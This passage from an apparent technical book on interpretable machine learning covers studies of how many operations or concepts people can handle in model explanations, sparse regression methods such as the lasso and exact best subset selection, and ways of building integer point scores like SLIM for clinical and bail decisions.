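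Researchers have measured few size limits on models themselves. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) still lists a tested counterpart to Miller's range as future work for explanations that use stored examples from tables of data. For image models, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports figures from Ramaswamy and others, who recommended at most 32 concepts per explanation to match people's preferences. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and participants were most accurate with no more than 8. A builder who relied only on people's preferences might therefore choose a size well above the one at which people are most accurate.

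### What happens as the operations add up

An operation count is useful because it applies to every type of model. Slack and colleagues preregistered their prediction that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose. They made their artificial data simple enough for every model to reach perfect test accuracy, and dropped a planned ten-feature dataset because pilot participants took so long.

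Each participant used all three types of model, in random order. The table gives the number of correct answers among the 930 people in the analysis. Its "what if" row covers the question about a slightly changed input.

| Task | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
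| Both correct | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would give about half correct answers on either question and a quarter on both. The tree's lead over each of the other models was statistically significant in every row. Logistic regression significantly beat the neural network on the "what if" question and on the combined score, but not on the original input, which Slack and colleagues suggest is because the two worksheets looked so similar.

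Participants took longer as the operation count rose, as predicted. Accuracy fell clearly with more operations only for trees, so that result is less general than the paper's abstract implies. The counts for logistic regressions and neural networks covered narrower ranges that did not overlap, so it is impossible to tell how much of the networks' difficulty came from the number of steps and how much from the type of model. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. That figure is rough because they had no other models of that size for comparison.

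Trees also had an easier format. Participants followed a diagram and compared numbers, while the other models required them to multiply decimals, often negative ones. A linear model with small whole-number coefficients might have done better. The better choice of model can also depend on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, linear weights helped people most with wine quality, where the features had fairly linear effects, and trees helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. Trees' lead over logistic regression is therefore not a reason to prefer them for every dataset.

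### Length, new concepts and repetition

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the contents of one type of model, the decision set, which is a collection of if-then rules that people scan for the one that applies. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a learning algorithm.

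They ran three experiments on recipes and three on medicines, with 150 recruits in each:

- The length experiments used sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output.
- The concept experiments introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts. Each one either had a name and a definition or appeared in full wherever a rule needed it.
- The repetition experiments varied how often the same input condition appeared, from 2 to 5 times.

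Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing the input would affect the recommendation's correctness. The analysis included the roughly 370 people who passed the practice questions.

New concepts added up to about 20 seconds to an answer, greater length up to about 10, and repetition a few at most. Each extra concept added an estimated 6 seconds in both settings, and each extra line about 1 second. New concepts had a significant effect on time for both recipes and medicines, length for only one of the two, and repetition for neither. Participants also rated longer sets and sets with more new concepts as harder to use. None of the variations significantly affected accuracy, but participants took longer to answer "what if" questions than plain predictions in most of the experiments and answered them less accurately overall.

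The task suggests why concepts burden readers more than repetition does. In an example from an earlier version of the study, a set defines "windy" as "coughing or checking the news". Before applying a rule about windy days, the reader has to find the definition, decide whether it holds and carry the result back to the rule, whereas a repeated condition only adds another line to glance at. Participants couldn't skip any concepts because the answer depended on all of them.

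More surprisingly, people answered about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full than when they used its name. This may not conflict with Miller's finding that larger chunks help, because these participants met new definitions in each question, while Smith needed long practice before his codes became useful. A doctor who sees "sepsis" in a rule already knows what it means. It therefore makes sense for builders to use terms their users already know and to be wary of inventing new ones to make a model look shorter.

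The earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), asked 600 recruits only to check recommendations. It also found that new concepts slowed people down and that spelling them out was faster. However, each extra line added 3 to 4 seconds, several times the later estimate, so it is uncertain how much lines slow people down compared with concepts. Repetition had a small effect in both studies. In the medical version, participants were slightly more accurate with more new concepts, perhaps because harder material made them concentrate.

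The weak effects on accuracy are partly due to the study's design. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. In their pilot studies, time limits made accuracy much worse, so people with a deadline may make mistakes where these participants took longer.

### Sparse explanations under time pressure

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of a deadline in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They studied post-hoc explanations, which describe a model's behaviour without changing the model. Each explanation gave weights to the features of one imaginary alien, and participants used the weights to predict whether the model would classify the alien as healthy or sick. Some participants received sparse explanations, in which most weights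 were zero, while others received full explanations, which matched the model as closely as possible with no limit on the number of weights.

The researchers first tried the explanations on simulated users, which were small decision trees that had learned the task from ten examples. To imitate a person in a hurry, they let some simulated users combine only the two largest weights with the alien's measurements. Sparse explanations worked better than full ones for these users and as well as full ones for the others.

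The participants' results only partly support this. Without time pressure, sparse explanations had no clear advantage, as expected. With time pressure, they did significantly better than full explanations among the better-scoring half of participants, but not among all participants. Selecting high scorers after the fact is a weak basis for a general claim, and each condition had a median of only ten people. The study also used a model that a sparse explanation could describe without losing accuracy. The finding fits the idea that people with little time benefit from less arithmetic, but it can't show how many features a whole model should have.

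In another task, participants had to decide whether the model had used a forbidden feature. Full explanations worked best, because the model often relied on that feature only slightly and a sparse explanation could leave it out. An auditor looking for a forbidden feature therefore needs to see even the small weights.

### A procedure for choosing the limit

The evidence is too thin for a universal number, but a builder can work out a limit for a particular setting:

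1. Write down who the user is, what they have to answer, how long they have and what they will have in front of them.
2. Choose a unit that fits the task. For working out one prediction, count operations. For examining the whole model, count all its coefficients, rules or leaves. For describing a feature's effect in general, count how many features interact with it.
3. Time a few users on single steps with the tools they will really have, and record how often they slip.
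4. Calculate how many steps fit in the time and how many keep errors acceptably rare, and take the smaller number.
5. Give users a model of that size, test them on it, and shrink it if they fail.

Suppose that a nurse has one minute per patient, a calculator and a card with a linear formula. In trials, nurses take 8 seconds to find each fact in the patient's record and 7 seconds to multiply it by its coefficient and add the result:

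largest number of features = 60 ÷ (8 + 7) = 4

If the hospital's computer prints the facts on the card, only the 7 seconds remain and eight features fit. Errors may then set a lower limit. If nurses slip in 1 percent of operations, independently, and each feature takes two operations, then:

chance of at least one slip = 1 − 0.99^(2 × number of features)

The chance of a wrong sum is about 15 percent for eight features and just under 10 percent for five. A hospital that can tolerate a wrong sum for one patient in ten should stop at five. The trials should take place under realistic pressure. In a press release about the work on interacting variables, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that overloaded workers may simplify a task and so make the wrong decision.

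Arithmetic hardly limits a defence lawyer with an afternoon and a spreadsheet, whose time goes mainly into checking the facts. At two minutes each, checking the 130 or so entries that COMPAS can require would take more than four hours, while checking three would take six minutes. A user with no card or screen must work from memory, more like the participants in the memory experiments. For that user, about four separate, familiar pieces is a reasonable starting point, though people can learn more with practice.

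Builders can automate part of this for explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes COGAM, a system that adjusts an explanation's complexity by comparing the number of visual chunks with the mental load the user can bear.

Users' opinions about size can't replace the test in step 5. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reduced equations for financial decisions to shorter equations, scorecards and simple tallies. The 36 respondents found the simpler forms easier, but their preferences for practical use depended on their profession. Dropping weak features barely reduced accuracy on the four datasets. Some simplified rules still classified cases well but no longer gave the same answers as the original equation. A hospital that shortens its formula to fit the card should therefore use the short version to calculate the score. Otherwise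 the nurse will be following a different calculation from the one that produced it.

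## Fitting a linear model that uses few features

A hospital may have a hundred facts about each patient in its records but find that its nurses can work reliably with a formula of five features. The builder has to decide which five to use and what coefficient to give each, and these decisions depend on each other. If older patients tend to stay longer, for example, length of stay partly stands in for age when the formula leaves age out, so it needs a different coefficient.

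### Counting the possible subsets

Ordinary linear regression sets the coefficients by least squares, which means choosing the values that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. A builder who wants a small model adds a limit, k, on the L0 count, usually without counting the constant:

minimise: sum over patients of (actual outcome − prediction)²

on condition that: at most k coefficients are non-zero

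Statisticians call this best subset selection. For a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission, builders more often use logistic regression, which measures error differently but can have the same limit.

For any one subset of features, a computer finds the best coefficients in a tiny fraction of a second. The difficulty is the number of subsets. The twelve facts in the larger readmission model have only 792 subsets of five, but a hundred facts have about 75 million. If the limit is ten features instead of five, the number is

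100! ÷ (10! × 90!) = 17,310,309,456,440

A computer that fitted a million subsets per second would need about 200 days to try them all. With a thousand candidate features, it would need about eight billion years.

Computers fit most models by adjusting the parameters little by little. That doesn't work here because a coefficient of 0.001 adds as much to the L0 count as a coefficient of 3, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust it. The problem is also NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every case quickly. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2020) recall in *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise, or Lasso?* that for many years statisticians thought the problem couldn't be solved for more than thirty-odd candidate features. They relied on substitutes, the best known of which is the lasso.

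### Why the lasso produces exact zeros

The lasso replaces the count with a quantity that changes gradually, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients:

minimise: ½ × average squared error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

Here β₁ is the coefficient of the first feature, β₂ that of the second, and so on. The builder chooses λ (lambda), the strength of the penalty. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso*, introduced the method in an equivalent form, which minimises the squared error while keeping the sum of absolute coefficients below a fixed total. Ridge regression penalises the squares instead:

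minimise: ½ × average squared error + ½ × λ × (β₁² + β₂² + …)

Both penalties pull coefficients towards zero, but only the lasso makes some of them exactly zero. A model with two features shows why. We can plot its coefficients as a point, with one coefficient on each axis. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, and least squares without a penalty gives coefficients of 3.0 and 0.3. The error then depends only on the point's distance from (3.0, 0.3).

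If the sum of the absolute coefficients may not exceed 2.5, the permitted models form a diamond with its corners on the axes. The nearest permitted point to (3.0, 0.3) is the corner at (2.5, 0), where the second coefficient is exactly zero. That corner is nearest for any starting value of the second coefficient between −0.5 and 0.5. Limiting the sum of squares instead gives a circle. If its radius is 2.5, the nearest point is about (2.49, 0.25), so the second coefficient shrinks but does not reach zero. A circle has no corners, and its nearest point lies on an axis only if one coefficient was already zero. When features are correlated, lines of equal error are ellipses instead of circles, but they still often meet the diamond at a corner.

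The same result follows from comparing how much the error term and the penalty change when a coefficient moves away from zero. Take the feature whose unpenalised coefficient is 0.3, and let λ be 0.5. Raising its coefficient from 0 to 0.01 reduces the error term by 0.00295. The lasso penalty for this step is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005, which exceeds the reduction in error, so the coefficient stays at zero. The ridge penalty is only ½ × 0.5 × 0.01², or 0.000025, so the step lowers the total of error and penalty. The lasso penalty grows at a constant rate from zero, but squaring makes the ridge penalty on a very small coefficient almost nothing, so with ridge some movement away from zero always lowers the total.

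For uncorrelated features on a common scale, each penalised coefficient depends only on the unpenalised coefficient b for the same feature:

lasso: b − λ if b is above λ; b + λ if b is below −λ; otherwise 0

ridge: b ÷ (1 + λ)

Statisticians call the lasso rule soft thresholding. Tibshirani noted that it has the same form as a rule Donoho and Johnstone had proposed for wavelets, which break a signal into simple components.

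A builder can also add a fixed penalty λ for every non-zero coefficient, whatever its size. Dropping a feature adds ½ × b² to the error term, so keeping it lowers the total of error and penalty only if ½ × b² is greater than λ. This penalty leaves the remaining coefficients unchanged. The table shows all three penalties applied to five features at a strength of 0.5.

| Unpenalised coefficient | Lasso | Ridge | Charge per feature |
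|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.93 | −1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |

The lasso moves every coefficient 0.5 closer to zero and sets any that would cross zero to exactly zero. Ridge divides every coefficient by 1.5, so a nurse would still have to look up all five features. With a fixed penalty of 0.5 per feature, the threshold is a coefficient of 1 or −1, because dropping that feature would add ½ × 1² = 0.5 to the error, the same amount as the penalty. Only the features with coefficients of 3.0 and −1.4 exceed this threshold and stay in the model.

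When features are correlated, each coefficient's best value depends on the others, so these formulas no longer give the answer in one step. A computer can still apply soft thresholding to one coefficient at a time, cycling through them until they stop changing. Hastie and colleagues used this method on 500 cases with 100 features and computed lasso models for 100 values of λ in less than a hundredth of a second on a laptop.

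Tibshirani's abstract says the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero and "hence" gives interpretable models. Whether that follows depends on how many nonzero coefficients remain. The Hannum clock, for example, still has 71 of them.

### Scaling, strength and refitting

The lasso penalty depends on the units of measurement. Adding 1 point of risk per day in hospital is the same as adding about 0.04 points per hour, but the penalty on the coefficient is 24 times smaller when the stay is measured in hours. Builders therefore standardise the features before fitting the model, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Afterwards they should convert the coefficients back, or the nurse would have to standardise every measurement. If the standard deviation of length of stay is 5 days, a standardised coefficient of 2.5 becomes 0.5 points per day.

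A lasso fitted to standardised features tends to drop rare conditions, even those with large effects. A yes-or-no feature for a condition that affects 1 percent of patients has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the condition adds 4 points to a patient's risk, its standardised coefficient is only 0.4, and in the uncorrelated case a lasso of strength 0.5 drops it. Age, with a standard deviation of 15 years and an effect of 0.2 points per year, has a standardised coefficient of 3.0 and stays. Dropping the condition lowers average accuracy only slightly, because few patients have it, but the predictions for those patients will be 4 points too low. A builder who finds this unacceptable can exempt the feature from the penalty.

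The next step is to choose the strength of the penalty, λ. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani gives a rough guide, observing that halving the sum of the absolute coefficients has an effect similar to finding the best subset of half the features. In the worked example, the absolute values of the unpenalised coefficients sum to 5.4. Setting λ to 0.85 halves this sum to 2.7 and leaves two of the five features, with coefficients of 2.15 and −0.55.

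Most builders choose λ by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, measure its error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. They do this for many values of λ and choose the one with the lowest average error. This procedure selects for predictive accuracy without limiting the model to what a nurse can manage. In simulations with more cases than features, Hastie and colleagues chose λ by a similar method on separate validation data, and the lasso kept many more features than the other methods. They explain that the coefficients in the sparser lasso models had shrunk too much for those models to predict well.

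A builder with a firm limit on the number of features can instead raise λ until the model meets it. In the worked example, getting down to two features requires a λ of at least 0.6. At 0.6, the remaining coefficients are 2.4 and −0.8, each 0.6 closer to zero than its least-squares value, because λ controls both how many features the lasso drops and how much it shrinks the rest.

Refitting separates these effects. The builder uses the lasso only to select features, then fits those features again by least squares, which restores 3.0 and −1.4 in the example. The relaxed lasso, in the simplified form that Hastie and colleagues tested, allows anything in between:

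final coefficient = γ × lasso coefficient + (1 − γ) × refitted coefficient

When γ (gamma) is 0.5, the two coefficients are 2.7 and −1.1. The builder chooses γ by trying several values on validation data, which adds negligible computing time.

Refitting on the same data used to select the features makes the result look more certain than it is, because the features were selected partly for happening to fit this sample well. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the same limitation for best subset selection, which doesn't automatically account for uncertainty after selection.

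### Adding one feature at a time

Forward stepwise selection is older than the lasso and simpler to describe. The computer starts with a model that has only a constant and tries adding each feature in turn. It keeps the one that reduces the squared error most, and repeats this until the model has k features, refitting all the coefficients each time. Choosing 10 features out of 100 this way means comparing 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 models, instead of 17 trillion.

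Stepwise selection can miss the best set of features because it never removes a feature it has added. Suppose that a patient's risk is exactly the sum of two uncorrelated, standardised features, emergency admissions and length of stay. The records also include the cost of care, which equals the same sum plus random variation with a variance of 1. Cost alone explains two-thirds of the variation in risk, and each of the other features alone explains half, so stepwise selection starts with cost. If the limit is two features, it then adds one of the others, and the pair explains three-quarters of the variation, whereas emergency admissions and length of stay together would have explained all of it.

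The lasso also fails here. A strong penalty selects only the cost and a weaker one selects all three features, so no penalty strength above zero gives the right pair. Refitting doesn't help a builder who can use only two features, because the only lasso selection within that limit is cost alone. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) criticizes the relaxed lasso more generally for sharing the lasso's weaknesses in choosing features, since it uses the lasso to choose them.

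Building a model in steps can still help to explain it. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) describes an explanation as a series of models, each of which changes one coefficient of the model before it. The smallest number of changes needed to reach a model is its L0 count, but the order of the changes also matters. In the paper's example, a model predicts children's ages from height and weight, with standardised coefficients of 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight. With no features, the mean squared error is 2.04. Adding height first reduces it to 1.13, and adding weight then reduces it to 0.25. Adding weight first raises the error to 4.74 and gives a model that makes no sense on its own, because the negative coefficient predicts lower ages for heavier children, who are generally older.

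Making the best single change at each step gives a much better first model (error 0.42) but a worse second one (error 0.39). A builder who has to teach the formula to nurses may accept a less accurate final model in exchange for a sensible first step. The L0 count is the same for all these routes.

### Proving that a subset is the best

In 2016, best subset selection became practical for much larger problems. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2016), in *Best subset selection via a modern optimization lens*, treated it as an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each feature gets a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

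−M × z ≤ coefficient ≤ M × z, for every feature

sum of all the switches ≤ k

If a switch is 0, its coefficient must be 0. If the switch is 1, the coefficient can be anything between −M and M. The builder must choose an M large enough not to rule out the best model.

General-purpose solvers for such problems use branch and bound, which discards large groups of subsets without trying them individually. The five-feature example is small enough to follow by hand, since a limit of two features gives ten possible pairs. Dropping a feature adds half its squared coefficient to the error term. For the five features, these increases are 4.5, 0.98, 0.18, 0.045 and 0.005. Suppose a quick method has already proposed the features with coefficients 3.0 and −1.4. Leaving out the other three adds 0.23 to the error term.

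1. The solver divides the ten pairs into those that include the first feature and those that don't.
2. Every pair without it costs at least 4.5, so the solver discards all six of them at once.
3. It divides the remaining four pairs by whether they include the second feature.
4. The three pairs without it cost at least 0.98, so the solver discards them too.

Only the proposed pair is left, and the solver has proved that it is the best.

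When features are correlated, how much the fit worsens after dropping one depends on which others are in the model. For each group of feature subsets, the solver finds a lower limit on the objective by solving an easier problem, in which the switches that include or exclude features can take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.4. Allowing more values cannot raise the minimum, so if that minimum is still worse than the best model found so far, no subset in the group can be better. The solver also tracks the gap between the best model's objective and the lowest limit among the remaining groups. A gap of 1 percent means that no subset could reduce the objective by more than 1 percent, and a gap of zero proves that the model is optimal.

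Bertsimas and colleagues found models and proved them optimal in minutes for problems with thousands of cases and hundreds of features. For problems with hundreds of cases and thousands of features, they found near-optimal models in minutes. Proving that a model was optimal often took longer than finding it. In one run by Hastie and colleagues with 500 cases and 100 features, the commercial solver Gurobi found the best of about 186 billion possible sets of eight features in about 3 minutes. For most problems of that size, they found that Gurobi needed an hour or more to finish.

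### Noise and the best subset

The subset that fits the training data best doesn't necessarily predict best. Bertsimas and colleagues reported that their method gave sparse models with better predictions than the lasso. Hastie and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of noise. They describe the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. Even a perfect model can explain only this share of the total variance:

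signal-to-noise ratio ÷ (1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

The original simulations used signal-to-noise ratios from about 2 to 10, at which a perfect model would explain between 67 and 91 percent of the variance. In the experience of Hastie and colleagues, even 50 percent is rare for noisy observational data, and 20 percent, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.25, may be more typical.

They simulated ten noise levels, with ratios from 0.05 to 6, and several sizes of dataset. They used separate validation data to choose each method's number of features and other settings. The lasso predicted better than best subset selection when there was a lot of noise, and worse when there was little. In one set of simulations with 500 cases and 100 features, of which five mattered, best subset selection overtook the lasso at a ratio of about 0.4. With 100 cases and 10 features, it did so at about 1.2. With 1,000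 features and no more than 100 cases, it often did not overtake the lasso at any noise level tested.

Shrinkage explains much of this. When the data are noisy, some irrelevant features fit the outcome well by chance. Best subset selection finds these chance fits more thoroughly than any other method and doesn't shrink their coefficients. A small change in the data can also change which subset it chooses, making the predictions jump. The lasso's predictions change gradually, and its smaller coefficients reduce the error from chance fits. When there is little noise, the same shrinkage distorts coefficients that least squares would have estimated well.

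The relaxed lasso did best overall, since it can shrink coefficients a lot or hardly at all. Forward stepwise selection performed much like best subset selection throughout. It had done poorly in the original study because that study chose the number of features using the AIC formula, which adds a fixed penalty for each parameter, while Hastie and colleagues used validation data for every method.

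These results probably understate what exact selection can do, because Hastie and colleagues allowed Gurobi only 3 minutes for each number of features. On average, Gurobi proved about 18 of 50 solutions optimal in the simulations with 500 cases and 100 features, and fewer than 2 of 50 in those with 1,000 features. They acknowledged that more time might have improved the results at low noise. They also found that the methods explained similar shares of the variance in absolute terms, and concluded that it makes sense to favour those that are easy to compute.

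The comparison with the plain lasso is less relevant to a hospital that can use only five features, because the lasso's good predictions often came from larger models. According to the published abstract, stepwise and best subset selection tend to give sparser models, especially when there is little noise. The relaxed lasso's models were about as sparse as the models from those two methods, except in noisy data, where it kept more features.

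Exact selection can also include shrinkage. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* adds a penalty on coefficient size to the best subset problem, a change designed for noisy data. In the worked example, combining the penalty per feature with the ridge penalty gives coefficients of 2.0, −0.93, 0, 0 and 0. The model keeps the same two features as before, but with smaller coefficients. The fastest exact methods of 2026 include this kind of ridge penalty.

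### Sizes that solvers can now handle

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for integer programs between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Programs written specifically for sparse regression improve on these general solvers. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, introduced a faster way to compute the lower limits for linear models and related models such as logistic regression. They improved the method in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods* (2026) and adapted it to graphics processors, which perform the same operation on many numbers at once.

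Those programs still examined one group of subsets at a time. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, process many groups at once on the graphics processor. Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026), in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, designed a program that can also do this, but they turned this feature off for the timings below to compare it more fairly with older programs.

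| Work | Data and model | Cases | Candidate features | Limit on features | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | Artificial, linear | 1,000 to 10,000 | 100,000 | Charge per feature | 4 to 6 minutes |
| Liu and Lodi | Artificial, linear | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 31 seconds |
| Liu and Lodi | Santander, linear | 4,459 | 4,735 | 10 | 52 seconds |
| Liu and Lodi | DOROTHEA, logistic | 2,300 | 89,989 | 45 | 37 minutes |
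| Liu and Lodi | Artificial, logistic | 500 | 500 | 10 | 72 minutes |

Liu and Lodi reached a gap of zero in every case, while Lucas and colleagues stopped at 1 percent. For the public Santander dataset, there are about 1.5 × 10³⁰ ways to choose ten features, but Liu and Lodi's program proved its choice optimal after examining about 22,000 groups. Gurobi made no useful progress on the same problem in three hours.

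The number of features is a poor predictor of how long a problem takes to solve. The slowest problem in the table has the fewest features. It has only 500 cases, each with a yes-or-no outcome, and some pairs of features have a correlation as high as 0.9. With so little information, many subsets probably fit almost equally well, so the solver can't discard them early. It had to examine 3.8 million groups, compared with about 3,900 for the logistic problem with 16,000 cases and 16,000 features. A hospital with a hundred candidate features and a few hundred patients may therefore wait longer than it would expect from the number of features.

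The times that Lucas and colleagues report are also shorter than a builder should expect in ordinary use. Their artificial features had a correlation of only 0.2, and they used the true answer, which they knew because they had generated the data, to choose the penalty per feature. A builder without that knowledge would have to try many values. A fixed limit of five features avoids most of this work, although the builder still has to choose the strength of the ridge penalty.

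A proof of optimality covers only the training data and the chosen objective, so the model may still predict poorly for new patients. With strongly correlated features, the chosen subset may also be unstable. The proof is useful mainly for judging faster methods, as Vidal and Ferry suggest for optimisation in general. If the five features from a refitted lasso give an error within 1 percent of the proven minimum, no other five could fit the training patients much better. If the error is 20 percent above the minimum, as could happen in the example with the cost of care, the builder should look at the exact solution.

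Builders may also prefer some features over others for reasons that are not in the data. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection* (2026) adds experts' beliefs about the features to the exact search. Most earlier methods that combined such knowledge with automatic selection modified the lasso, so they could not guarantee finding the best subset. Liu and Lodi's program can also list every subset whose objective is within a chosen margin of the best. The hospital could then choose from that list the set of five facts that nurses can find most quickly in a patient's record.

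## Building point scores, rule lists and small trees that can be worked by hand

Suppose that the hospital has cut its model to three yes-or-no facts about each patient and fitted a logistic regression:

total = −2.2 + 0.9 × (several emergency admissions) + 0.45 × (lives alone) + 0.4 × (stay over seven days)

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Each fact counts as 1 if true and 0 if not, and e is about 2.718. A patient who had several emergency admissions and a long stay, but lives with others, has a total of −0.9 and a risk of 29 percent. Although the model is very sparse, a nurse may make a mistake when adding decimals with different signs, and then needs a scientific calculator to convert the total into a risk.

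A scoring system avoids both difficulties. The user adds small whole numbers and looks up the total in a printed table that a computer filled in beforehand. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke for patients with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply). A 78-year-old with diabetes has two points, which corresponds to a risk of 4.0 percent in the table. A panel of experts chose these points without fitting them to data. To derive points from its own records, a hospital has to turn fitted coefficients into whole numbers or search for good whole numbers directly.

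### From coefficients to points

Rounding 0.9, 0.45 and 0.4 to the nearest whole number gives 1, 0 and 0, which drops two of the three features. A patient who lives alone and had a long stay, but no more than one emergency admission, has a risk of 21 percent under the full formula. The rounded formula gives 10 percent, the same as for a patient with none of the three risk factors.

Doubling the coefficients first gives 1.8, 0.9 and 0.8, which round to 2, 1 and 1. All three features survive, and the patient described at the start scores 2 + 1 = 3 points. To fill in the risk table, the computer has to reverse the scaling:

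risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(points ÷ multiplier − 2.2)))

With a multiplier of 2, three points mean a risk of 33 percent, which is too high because all three coefficients were rounded up. A multiplier of 2.25 leads to the same points, but brings the table closer to the original formula:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% | 40% |

The patient's risk is now 30 percent, compared with 29 percent under the full formula. Improving the multiplier adds no work for the nurse, who never sees it.

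Multiplying coefficients by a larger number before rounding them loses less precision but makes the sums harder. Developers have usually chosen the multiplier by convention. The points in SAPS II, a score for patients in intensive care, are coefficients multiplied by 10 and rounded. Rounding does more damage to lasso models because the lasso has already shrunk their coefficients. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lasso model with coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a feature with a coefficient of 1.45 counts the same as one with 0.83.

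### Select, regress and round

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, propose a recipe that anyone who knows basic statistics can follow. The builder selects a few features, fits a logistic regression to them, scales the coefficients so that the largest is 10, and rounds them to whole numbers. In the readmission example this gives 10, 5 and 4 points. These are nearly proportional to the original coefficients, but the total the nurse has to add up can reach 19.

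Their main example concerns judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial or to set bail. They used two features that experts already knew to be strong predictors of missing a court date:

| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

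One possible rule is to release anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 35-year-old who has missed one court date has 8 points and is released, while a 23-year-old with the same record has 12 and faces bail.

The data came from 165,000 cases of non-violent offences in one large city. Jung and colleagues estimated that the rule would release 84 percent of defendants, while judges had released 69 percent. The share who failed to appear in court would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. Rules based on the two features did almost exactly as well as a random forest with 64 features.

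For detained defendants, these figures depend on a statistical model of how they would have behaved if released. The model assumes that judges did not act on warning signs missing from the records. Jung and colleagues tested how much a hidden factor could change the result and found their conclusions robust. The near-tie with the random forest is easier to trust than the comparison with judges, since hidden factors probably bias the results for the simple rules and the random forest in similar ways. Jung and colleagues also tried the recipe on 22 public datasets, and the simple rules were competitive with standard machine-learning methods on many of them.

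### Searching for whole numbers directly

Rounding treats whole numbers as an afterthought, so it can spoil a model that was good before. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, make them part of the problem from the start. Their method, SLIM, solves an integer program:

minimise: share of patients misclassified + C × (number of features used) + ε × (sum of the absolute points)

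on condition that: all points are whole numbers, for example from −10 to 10

C is the most training accuracy the builder will give up to remove one feature. If C is 0.01, a feature stays only if removing it would lower accuracy on the training patients by more than 1 percentage point. The last term is so small that it only breaks ties. Without it, the solver might give two features 2 points each when 1 point each would classify every patient the same way.

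Builders can add further conditions. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a screening score for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They asked for at most five features and for no more than 20 percent of healthy patients to be flagged. They also ruled out points that contradicted medical knowledge, such as a lower score for high blood pressure. From 1,922 patient records with 33 yes-or-no features, SLIM produced this score in an hour of computing:

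- aged 60 or over: 4 points
- high blood pressure: 4 points
- body mass index of 30 or more: 2 points
- body mass index of 40 or more: another 2 points
- female: −6 points.

A total above 1 predicts apnoea. In cross-validation the score detected 61 percent of the patients with apnoea and wrongly flagged 21 percent of the others, slightly over the limit. The best lasso model that met the doctors' conditions detected only 29 percent. Ridge regression detected 66 percent, but used 30 features. The plain lasso used here shrinks its coefficients, and refitting them might have narrowed the gap.

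The doctors also put the score into words. For a man, it predicts apnoea if he is 60 or over, has high blood pressure or has a body mass index of at least 30. For a woman, they wrote that it requires a body mass index of at least 40 together with one of the other two conditions. But a woman of 65 with high blood pressure and normal weight has 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, so the score predicts apnoea for her too. A woman needs any two of the three conditions, with the body mass index threshold set at 40. The five numbers are easy to add, but either the doctors who commissioned the score or the people who reported their summary missed one combination when describing the whole model.

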